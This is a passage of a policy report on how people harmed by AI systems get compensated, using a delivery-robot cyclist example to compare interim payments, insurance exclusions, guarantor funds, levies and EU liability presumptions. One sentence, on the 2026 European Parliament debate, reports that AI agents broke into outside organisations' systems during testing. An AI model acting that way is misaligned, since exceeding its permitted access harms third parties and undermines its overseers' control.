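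Not all of the 4.8 million is wasted. Some of the 400 will have real injuries that a robot may well have caused, but won't be able to prove it. Others will have been hurt by something else and spent the money on treatment they needed. Money paid to people who invented an injury is wasted, but the 40% failure rate in the example doesn't show how many claims are dishonest.

A quick check before payment can reduce the loss. For example, a check might cost 1,000 per claim and turn away 250 of the 400 people whose claims will fail, but also 50 of the other 600. Mistaken payments would then fall to 2.25 million, or 1.8 million after recovering a fifth. Adding 1 million for the checks brings the total cost to 2.8 million, compared with 4.8 million without them. The 50 people with valid claims who were turned away would have to wait for the ordinary process. A stricter check would reduce the cost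 of mistakes further but leave more valid claimants waiting, and the French Mediator case shows how long a thorough check can take.

### Should people have to pay it back?

English courts can order a claimant to repay all or part of an interim payment, and can award the defendant interest on any overpayment. The risk of repayment discourages weak claims and makes insurers more willing to pay early, but it also makes the payment less useful. A cyclist who might have to return £15,000 in two years may leave it in the bank instead of paying for physiotherapy, and one who spends it may end up in debt.

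Trying to recover money from everyone may not raise much. If pursuing each of the 400 people costs 1,000, the payers spend 400,000 to recover 1.2 million. Most of that will probably come from people who saved the money or have other assets, because those who spent it on rent have little to return.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state paid benefits in advance and checked entitlement later, and officials could demand a whole year's money back over a small mistake. Many families later needed compensation because of those demands. A compensation scheme that pays injured people early and then demands repayment whenever a claim fails could do similar harm.

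It would be better to demand repayment from people who lied about the injury or the accident, and to write off most other losses. If most of the 400 claimants were honest, most of the 4.8 million would not be recovered. Insurers could include that cost in their premiums, but a single defendant under a court order could not spread it this way and would have good reason to oppose letting claimants keep the money.

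## Who pays when there is no insurer to turn to?

Pay-first rules for cars depend on insurance, and English interim payments usually do too when the defendants blame each other. The operator of the delivery robot may have a liability policy that doesn't cover the injury, because many American insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from their commercial policies.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content). Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that the exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, counts more than 60 insurance groups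 that have filed to adopt AI exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

Some exclusions are much broader than the standard form. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the robot's operator could lose its cover if a cyclist's lawyer mentions AI in the claim, even if a loose wheel turns out to have caused the accident.

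Insurers that file for an exclusion do not always use it. AIG, for example, has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Injury claims are also among the better covered. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted a broker's chart showing how eight types of policy treat 14 AI risks. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but bodily injury and property damage from AI defects remain insurable for now. The cyclist therefore probably has a better chance of an insured payout than someone harmed by a chatbot's advice, although it is unclear whether a robot's navigation software counts as generative AI.

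An operator also still owes compensation when its insurance policy excludes the claim. The largest developers mostly rely on their own funds anyway. Allen cites a report that OpenAI has cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks, and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. Injured people may go unpaid if a small deployer has few assets and a policy that excludes their claim.

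A deployer without insurance may recover little from its supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If a robot operator paid 20,000 a year for software on similar terms and owed 2 million for a brain injury, it could recover at most 20,000 from the supplier. The injured person did not sign that contract, so they can still sue the supplier, but they have to prove the case against it.

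### How one injury falls between policies

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The pharmacy's general liability policy would normally cover bodily injury but now excludes generative AI. Its technology errors policy covers faulty software, but such policies commonly exclude bodily injury. Its cyber policy covers break-ins and stolen data, neither of which occurred. The directors' policy might cover a shareholder suit over their failure to supervise the chatbot, but it may also exclude AI, and it would not pay the customer in any case.

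Each insurer narrows its own policy without regard to the others, so their combined exclusions can leave a loss that no policy covers. Fenwick calls this "gap risk". A business may not discover the gap until someone makes a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. *Gallagher Re* (2026), a reinsurance broker's report, predicts that AI will create a growing category of liability that businesses carry without insurance.

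Insurers have reasons for this caution. The Geneva Association identifies three problems with generative AI: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too high, and customers know far more than insurers about how they use the technology. Its survey also suggests that the heaviest users of AI, and firms that have already had serious incidents, may be the keenest to buy cover. Losses so far range from the C$812 Air Canada had to pay over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

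Abraham and Sharkey expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated, and they could cite the specialist insurers that now sell AI policies. But these policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, and buying one is voluntary, so the pharmacy's customer benefits only if the pharmacy bought one.

### Four proposals to bring insurers back

Allen wrote his September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes one of its recommendations. He proposes four measures:

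- The federal standards agency NIST would run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation near-misses, so that insurers could estimate how often losses occur. A separate law would make companies report severe incidents.
- State and federal officials would agree how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
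- The government would prepare to cover catastrophic losses above a layer of private insurance and a pool funded by the industry.
- States or the federal government would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against safety standards. This is Fathom's idea.

The deadline would help injured people most directly, because a deployer that knew it had no cover could look for some before an accident. The database would take years to affect what insurers sell.

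Licensed verification could leave claimants worse off. Under an Ohio bill that Allen treats as a model, courts would presume that a verified company is not liable for the risks the verifier checked. To overcome this, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed a risk found later. The cyclist would probably lose a claim based on ordinary carelessness if the robot had been verified. Insurers might then offer cheap cover because they would rarely have to pay. Connecticut's milder version, enacted in June 2026, gives verification only a defined weight as evidence.

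Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. That would deal with personal conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still want repeat business from the developers.

The catastrophe layer is modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created a similar layer for American nuclear power. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses that Act as its model. Allen cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Allen says the government's layer would cost nothing if it was never needed, but a promise to cover extreme losses can make companies less careful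 even if no one ever claims on it.

Allen also wants the law to define in advance which AI failures qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether a $1.4 billion loss counted as an act of war, and they did not settle until January 2024. The American terrorism insurance programme avoids some of these disputes by having the Treasury secretary certify each event. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* presents the programme as valuable mainly for its annual data collection, which combines a kind of war-gaming with insurance underwriting.

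A backstop of this kind reimburses insurers, so a cyclist with a 60,000 claim would never deal with it. But the nuclear scheme shows that insurers can pay quickly when a law has already settled who must pay. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return only what they had not spent. Some families returned a total of several thousand dollars.

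### Three guarantor funds

A guarantor fund is a body set up by law to pay injured people when no insurer or solvent defendant does. Existing funds differ in what a claimant must show before the fund pays, and therefore in which disputes they can avoid.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Every motor insurer must belong to it and pay a levy based on its market share, so insured drivers bear the cost through their premiums. The Bureau does not cap compensation for injuries, but it can refuse passengers who knew that the driver was uninsured. If an uninsured driver does not pay a court judgment within seven days, the Bureau must pay it and can then try to recover the money from the driver. The Bureau settles many claims without a judgment.

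When nobody can trace the driver, the Bureau investigates the accident and decides what a court would have awarded. A claimant who disagrees can go to an arbitrator. An AI fund would need a similar power to handle harm caused by an anonymous scammer's deepfake or an unidentifiable robot.

The victim still has to show that the driver was at fault, which is difficult when the car was driving itself. The 2018 Act makes the insurer liable, so if the owner is uninsured, there may be no insurer or careless driver to claim against. The Law Commissions recommended closing this gap, and the plan is for the Bureau to cover uninsured self-driving vehicles too. The Bureau's agreement with the government would have to treat the vehicle's behaviour as grounds for payment, as the Act does.

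France's medical accident office, ONIAM, goes further and compensates some patients even when nobody was at fault. Parliament created it in 2002, and public health insurance provides most of its money. It covers only serious harm, such as a permanent disability rated above 24% or at least six months off work. The patient applies to a regional commission, which arranges a free expert examination and should give its opinion within six months. If the commission finds a doctor or hospital at fault, their insurer has four months to make an offer. If nobody was at fault and the harm is serious enough, ONIAM makes the offer within the same period. Payment is due a month after the patient accepts.

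ONIAM also pays the patient when the insurer refuses or fails to make an offer, or when the doctor has no insurance. It then claims the money back, and a court can add a penalty of up to 15% against the insurer. If the judge later decides that the doctor was not liable, the patient keeps the money, and so does not face the risk of repayment that a cyclist with an interim payment in England would.

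These deadlines add up to 11 months. In 2017 the Cour des comptes, France's national auditor, reported that compensation took nearly three years on average and criticised ONIAM's weak efforts to recover money from insurers.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is the closest model for paying people while a company disputes their claims. Congress gave the fund its present role in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill, and financed it mainly through a tax on oil, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025. A fisherman who loses income claims first from the ship's owner. If the owner denies the claim, or 90 days pass without a settlement, the fisherman can either sue or apply to the fund, but not both at once. The fund pays proven losses and recovers what it can from the owner. The 1990 law capped the fund's spending at $1 billion per spill. Claims for lost income must reach the fund within three years.

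Recovery has worked fairly well for oil. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated in 2007 that 51 large spills since 1990 had cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion, and that those responsible had paid 72% to 78% of this. Ships have identifiable owners who must show that they can pay, but this may not be true of a company that adapts a free AI model. The fund does not compensate people for physical injuries, so it has never had to value a case like the cyclist's.

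| Fund | What the claimant must show | Main source of money | Time limits on payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor Insurers' Bureau | An uninsured or untraced driver was at fault | Levy on motor insurers | Seven days after the driver must pay a judgment |
| ONIAM | Medical care caused serious harm | Public health insurance | Six months for an opinion, four for an offer, one to pay |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | A spill caused financial loss or damage | Tax on oil | Ship owner has 90 days to settle before the fund can step in |

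If a robot fund copied the oil fund's rule, the cyclist would first claim compensation from the operator, then turn to the fund if the dispute about the map was still unresolved after 90 days. The 15,000 in bills due in the first three months would still have to be paid before the compensation arrived, unless the fund could also make an interim payment.

### Funds designed for AI

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits. Courts generally limit liability to harm that a defendant could have foreseen, and some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody could have foreseen, so victims may have no claim. The schemes would pay these victims, and also people whose claims would be too expensive or complicated to take to court.

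Erdélyi and Erdélyi would give each industry its own scheme, run by its existing regulator, and require AI companies to join. Companies would pay in advance, with riskier ones paying more. Victims would explain their claim without facing an opponent, and would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. Erdélyi and Erdélyi borrow this process from the law professor Tracy Pearl, who suggested a fund for people hurt by self-driving cars. Pearl would have taxed both the sellers and the buyers of the cars, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi would charge only the industry. They leave open how large a loss must be to qualify, so it is unclear whether someone with a broken collarbone could claim.

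In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for death or injury limited to €2 million. It rejected a publicly funded European scheme to fill gaps in insurance. But it encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as an accident whose costs far exceeded the compensation limits, or harm from a system not yet classed as high-risk and therefore uninsured. The European Commission proposed a narrower directive on AI liability in 2022 and formally withdrew it in 2025.

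Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, argues for using public money to compensate people injured in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a new product on real people under supervision and the regulator temporarily relaxes some rules. The money would come from a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on vaccine injury programmes. Tran's main reason is that a state which designs and supervises the test has helped to create the risk. The scheme would also spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, make the public more willing to accept the tests, and reduce the burden on small companies, particularly in poorer countries.

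The argument from shared responsibility is persuasive when the injured person never agreed to take part in the test, such as a pedestrian on a street where the state has waived a safety rule, but it does not explain why the state should pay the full cost. A regulator could require each company to deposit money or buy insurance before the test, and use public funds only if the deposit or insurance ran out. Tran leaves open how the state and the industry would divide the cost, and whether the scheme would replace lawsuits.

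Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would cover the rest, with shares based on how risky each company was. This resembles the American associations that make insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. The others would pay only after a court had found the first company liable and that company had run out of money, so victims would still have to wait for the whole lawsuit.

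### An insurer owned by AI companies

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Because members would pay for each other's accidents, the mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist criticise ordinary lawsuits as slow and say that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations.

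Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, had earlier pointed to a mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick. Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) a job at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Allen reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and that they arguably financed more attacks by reimbursing ransoms. A mutual has less reason to compete for customers, so it might be stricter.

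A mutual would help injured people if the robot's operator and its software supplier both belonged to it. The same insurer would pay no matter which of them was responsible, so it could leave the argument about the map until later. But the proposal is for the leading developers, and a small robot operator would probably not be a member. A mutual is also a liability insurer, so it can refuse to pay until someone proves that a member is liable. Shipowners' mutuals traditionally went further and reimbursed a member only after the member had paid the victim, which left victims with nothing if the shipowner was bankrupt.

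### Does a fund avoid the argument about causation?

Supporters of AI compensation funds say that victims lose ordinary claims because nobody can explain what the system did. A fund can drop the questions of whether a company was careless, whether the software was defective and which company should pay. It still has to decide whether the AI system caused the harm, or it would have to pay for unrelated injuries. A fund therefore helps less when causation is the hard part to prove.

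The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant although its makers took great care. If the family has a 95% chance of proving that the robot caused the injury but only a 30% chance of proving fault, and the two are independent, it has about a 29% chance of winning in court. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide might have a 40% chance of proving causation and a 70% chance of proving fault, or 28% overall on the same assumption. A no-fault fund that judged causation as a court does would raise the first family's chance of being paid to 95%, but the second family's only to 40%. The fund could still make the dispute over causation cheaper for the second family by paying for the expert, as ONIAM does, though not necessarily quicker.

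Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault schemes can also encourage carelessness. A scheme can respond by adjusting awards to the circumstances or by claiming money back from the company, but then somebody has to investigate those circumstances, which takes time and money. Some critics therefore see little practical difference between such a scheme and a lawsuit. This objection is weaker if the fund pays first and investigates later, as the oil fund can. The fund then has to wait instead of the victim, although the cost of the investigation remains.

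The other main objection is that taxpayers would bear the risks of private companies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments support vaccines and renewable energy because they clearly benefit the public, and that it is harder to justify spending public money to underwrite private risk in technologies without a clear public benefit. If a company keeps the profit from a delivery robot while the state pays for the injuries, the company has too little reason to make the robot safer.

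A government can back a fund without bearing the final cost, by lending it money after an unusually bad year and recovering the loan from later levies. The American terrorism programme can recover public money through surcharges on later insurance premiums. Taxpayers would lose only if the industry shrank or failed before it repaid the loan. A loan is therefore much easier to defend for ordinary commercial AI than a fund that relies on taxes every year. Taxes make more sense when a public body runs the system, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.

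### Who should pay the levy?

An AI fund could charge companies according to their revenue, how much people use their systems, or how much harm those systems are likely to cause. Suppose two delivery companies have robots that travel the same distance and together injure 200 people a year. If the fund pays each injured person 60,000, it needs 12 million a year. Company A has revenue of 90 million and injures 50 of those people, while Company B has revenue of 30 million and injures the other 150.

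| Levy based on | Company A pays | Company B pays | B's saving if it prevents 30 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9 million | 3 million | 0.45 million |
| Distance travelled | 6 million | 6 million | 0.9 million |
| Injuries caused | 3 million | 9 million | 1.8 million |

Better sensors for company B would cost 1 million a year and prevent 30 injuries, which would save the fund 1.8 million. B would buy them only under the levy based on injuries, because A would get half of the saving under one of the other two levies and most of it under the other.

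A revenue levy is the easiest to collect, because companies already report their revenue to tax authorities. But a company pays more if its robots are expensive because they are safe. A levy on use makes sense when each extra mile adds danger, since it discourages trips that are not worth their risk. It works less well for chatbots, where a million questions about recipes may do less harm than one conversation with a suicidal teenager. The oil tax has a similar weakness, because the tax on a barrel is the same whether the tanker carrying it is sound or rusty.

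Risk-based levies give the best incentives in theory, but the fund has to measure risk. Friedman suggests a formula that combines the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but none shows whether a company tests its products properly. Accident records measure risk more directly but are unreliable for small companies, because an operator that can expect one injury every two years may have none for five years through luck. Companies charged by their record would also have a reason to hide accidents and deny that their robots caused them.

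A fund could instead charge a simple levy on use and recover its payments from the companies responsible. In the example, B would pay half of the fund's costs in advance and could face a further claim for each injury its robots caused. Even if the fund recovered only two-thirds of what it paid for B's accidents, preventing 30 injuries would save B 1.2 million in claims and 0.3 million in levies, enough to justify the sensors.

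## Does easing the burden of proof bring payment sooner?

Few of the compensation funds proposed for AI exist, so most people injured by an AI system still have to win a claim or settle one. Legislators and courts can make that easier in four main ways, each of which changes what the claimant has to prove.

The weakest way to ease the burden of proof is disclosure, where a court orders the company to hand over its records but the claimant still has to prove everything. Under a rebuttable presumption, the claimant proves certain simpler facts, and the court then treats a harder point such as causation as proved unless the company disproves it. The US vaccine injury table works this way. A reversed burden requires the company to disprove the point from the start, as Japan's law on motor injuries does for defects in the vehicle.

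An irrebuttable presumption is the strongest kind, because the company cannot disprove the presumed fact. American law has one for coal miners. If an X-ray shows the most serious form of black lung disease, the miner counts as totally disabled by it, whatever other evidence the mine's owner has.

| Tool | What the cyclist has to prove | What the robot's operator can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A defect and causation, with the help of the operator's logs | Anything |
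| Rebuttable presumption | Simpler facts, such as a breach of a safety rule | The simpler facts are wrong, or the robot did not cause the fall |
| Reversed burden | The injury and the robot's involvement | The robot did not cause the fall, if the operator can prove it |
| Irrebuttable presumption | Simpler facts | The simpler facts are wrong |

Even the last tool leaves something to dispute, since the mine's owner can still bring a doctor who reads the X-ray differently.

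### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, combines disclosure with rebuttable presumptions. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The new directive lists software as a product, which Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, says includes AI systems and software that runs as a cloud service. A European claimant should therefore largely not face the argument that OpenAI is making in California about whether ChatGPT is a product.

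The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. If a robot sold in 2025 received a new map in 2027, the parties could spend months arguing about which directive applies.

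Only individuals can claim as injured persons, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or the loss of private data. A parent who sends money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice has suffered none of these.

For physical injuries, the directive removes much of the dispute over who pays. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate, including software and connected digital services. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and none can limit that liability by contract. If the operator built the delivery robot itself, the cyclist could therefore claim the full 60,000 from the operator even if a defective map caused the injury.

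The directive generally does not make an operator liable if it only bought the robot and runs it. The cyclist would have to claim against the manufacturer or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

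### How Articles 9 and 10 work

Suppose the operator did build the robot and first used it in 2027. The cyclist sues and asks for the logs. Under Article 9, the cyclist must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps a witness statement, photographs of the street and the hospital record. The court can then order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider trade secrets, but it can protect them with confidentiality measures instead of refusing the request. It can also order the operator to present the data in an understandable form, which matters when the logs contain millions of sensor readings.

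Article 10 keeps the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant, but the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The operator fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The cyclist shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The cyclist shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

The third situation is less useful than it looks, because the cyclist has to show that the malfunction caused the injury. The operator disputes this if it says the cyclist had already skidded on the wet tram rail.

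Under a separate presumption, once the cyclist has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". A broken collarbone is typical of being hit by a robot that fails to detect cyclists. It is also typical of a skid, but the operator now has to prove the skid. This is an advantage over the pay-first rules for vehicles, most of which require the victim to prove that the vehicle caused the injury.

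The last presumption is for cases that are too technical to prove normally. If the cyclist faces "excessive difficulties" despite disclosure, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive does not define "likely". In Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be fully convinced of a fact, the presumption should lower the standard considerably. In Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, it may change little. The presumption also tends to come late in a case, because the court must see what disclosure produced before it can decide that the difficulties remain.

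### How a company can answer

The operator can rebut each of these presumptions. It could produce a log showing that the robot was stationary when the cyclist fell, or have an expert testify that the map was correct. The directive does not specify how strong this evidence has to be.

The operator also has separate defences. It can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. One French Mediator patient lost her provisional payment because of this defence. The defence is now narrower for software, because the relevant period can last as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control. The operator in the example therefore couldn't escape liability by showing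 that the robot worked perfectly until the new map arrived.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that deleted its logs before the cyclist sued can therefore argue that it did not breach the duty, and the first presumption may not apply. The cyclist would then have to rely on the rule for excessive difficulty.

### Which countries have adopted it

Governments have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to a late-summer review by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. By 4 December, Austria had consulted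 on a draft but had no government bill before parliament.

The delay matters to claimants because, under EU law, an individual usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in a country without a new law would have to ask the court to read the old law as generously as its wording allows.

National laws also differ, even though the directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows it to. A company sued in Finland or Sweden would have a good reason to argue that the softer wording breaks EU law, and until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it, the easier test could make cases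 longer.

### The directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive does not cover careless businesses that only use an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to help with claims against them, and would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explained that victims could use it against developers, providers or users, for any damage that national law covers, including breaches of privacy. Both individuals and companies could have claimed.

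Under the proposal, a court could order a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, as the evidence was meant to prove. The company could rebut this presumption, according to the text on EU Monitor. The power to order preservation would have helped prevent the loss of logs, at least if the claimant acted before they were deleted.

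The second part was a presumption of causation. The claimant first had to establish fault, meaning a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred" (McCormick, 2022, *New EU liability rules on AI*). If it was also reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the AI system, the court would presume the causal link.

But the court would presume only that the company's fault led to what the AI system did. The claimant would still have to prove that the system's output caused the injury. If an operator had skipped a required map check, the court would presume that the missing check made the robot swerve, but the cyclist would still have to prove that the robot, not the tram rail, caused the fall. A family suing over a suicide would have had the same difficulty linking the conversation to the death.

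The Commission abandoned the proposal in its 2025 work programme, adopted that February. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) gives the Commission's reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and also mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules. Parliament was also divided. In May its internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. In December the legal affairs committee declined by a large majority to challenge the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, thought this probably ended the proposal for good.

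The subject came up again in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. In a debate on 22 October, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her concern about testing is sensible, because a manufacturer can defend itself under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, already provides a full set of rules.

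*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission in the same debate, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote, and said that existing laws already covered parts of the problem. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected in an earlier interview that fines under that law can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

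Benifei is right about the fines, but reviving the dropped 2022 directive would only make fault easier to prove, and victims would still have to do much of that work. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* explains that victims would then no longer need to prove fault, though they would still need to prove causation.

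### What courts have done without new laws

Courts began easing proof of causation long before AI. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters in California fired at a quail at the same time, and a pellet hit Charles Summers in the eye. Both hunters had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet. The state's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could.

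In Fairchild v. Glenhaven (2002), Britain's House of Lords considered the claims of workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to the dust. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had started the cancer, so under the but-for test every employer would have escaped liability. The judges held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in another case, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages, and Parliament quickly passed a law restoring full liability for mesothelioma.

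Both decisions would help the cyclist only if the operator, the software supplier and any other defendant had all been careless. That is usually in doubt in the robot example, since the map company may be the only one that made a mistake. The decisions also help little when the wet tram rail is a possible cause. An earlier House of Lords decision, Wilsher v. Essex (1988), is closer to that problem. A premature baby lost most of his sight, and a hospital's mistake with oxygen was one of five possible causes. The judges refused to presume that the mistake was the cause.

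In Boston Scientific, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015, a manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers might fail early, and surgeons replaced the devices. Nobody could show that the pacemakers removed from two patients had been faulty. The court held that if products in a group have a potential defect, a court may treat every product in that group as defective. The manufacturer could also owe the cost of the replacement operations.

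This reasoning suits software, because every robot with the same version runs the same code. If other robots of the same model had failed to detect cyclists, the cyclist might not need to prove that the robot involved had the same fault. But the court relied on the very high level of safety that patients with heart implants can expect, and a judge may expect less of a delivery robot. The decision also concerned proof of the defect, so the cyclist would still have to link the defect to the fall.

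In Sanofi Pasteur (2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccinations. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a connection. The Court of Justice held that a national court could still find a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence. Such evidence might include the short time between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports. But national law could not treat causation as automatically proved whenever a fixed list of such facts was present.

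Of these decisions, Sanofi Pasteur would help the cyclist most with the dispute over the tram rail. The cyclist could point out that the fall happened just as the robot swerved, that other robots swerved at the same junction after the map update, and that the shoulder had been healthy before. A judge could find causation from this without an expert explaining the software. The operator could answer with its own circumstantial evidence, such as rain that evening and earlier falls at the same rail.

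### Likelier to win, but how much sooner?

A presumption doesn't oblige anyone to pay while the parties argue about whether it applies or the company has rebutted it. It can still shorten the wait by making a settlement easier. In the earlier two-year case, the cyclist borrows at 25% a year and the insurer earns 5%. Suppose that without a presumption, the cyclist puts the chance of winning 60,000 at 80% and the insurer puts it at 50%.

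| Situation | Cyclist's estimate of winning | Insurer's estimate | Least the cyclist would accept now | Most the insurer would pay now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 80% | 50% | 39,600 | 27,200 |
| Both agree that a presumption applies | 90% | 90% | 45,600 | 49,000 |
| Only the cyclist thinks it applies | 90% | 50% | 45,600 | 27,200 |

Leaving legal costs aside, the two sides can settle only in the second row. In the third, the presumption has moved them further apart. Faster payment therefore depends on both sides seeing early on that the presumption applies. They can usually tell whether a company ignored a disclosure order, but they will often disagree about whether difficulties are "excessive", at least until higher courts have ruled on a few cases.

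A presumption can also increase the insurer's gain from waiting. If the presumption raises the cyclist's chance of winning from 70% to 90%, the expected award is larger, so the insurer saves about 5,000 by paying two years later, up from about 3,900.

Nobody can yet measure the new directive's effect on waiting times, because it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Commission has to evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, including its costs and benefits and the availability of insurance, but is not specifically required to cover time to payment. The directive also creates a public database, but it will contain only final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. Researchers could not use it to check whether the presumptions sped up settlements, because cases that settle quickly will not be in it.

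The older cases took years to decide. The supreme court decided Summers's case three years after he was shot. In Boston Scientific, the ruling came almost ten years after surgeons replaced the pacemakers in 2005. The claimants were German health insurers trying to recover the cost, so the patients had not had to wait for the courts for their operations. The Frenchman in Sanofi Pasteur sued in 2006 and died in 2011. His family won the point of principle in 2017, but the French courts still found the evidence insufficient and rejected the claim. Cases that make new law are among the slowest, so these waits are not typical, and later claimants may have settled sooner because of these rulings.

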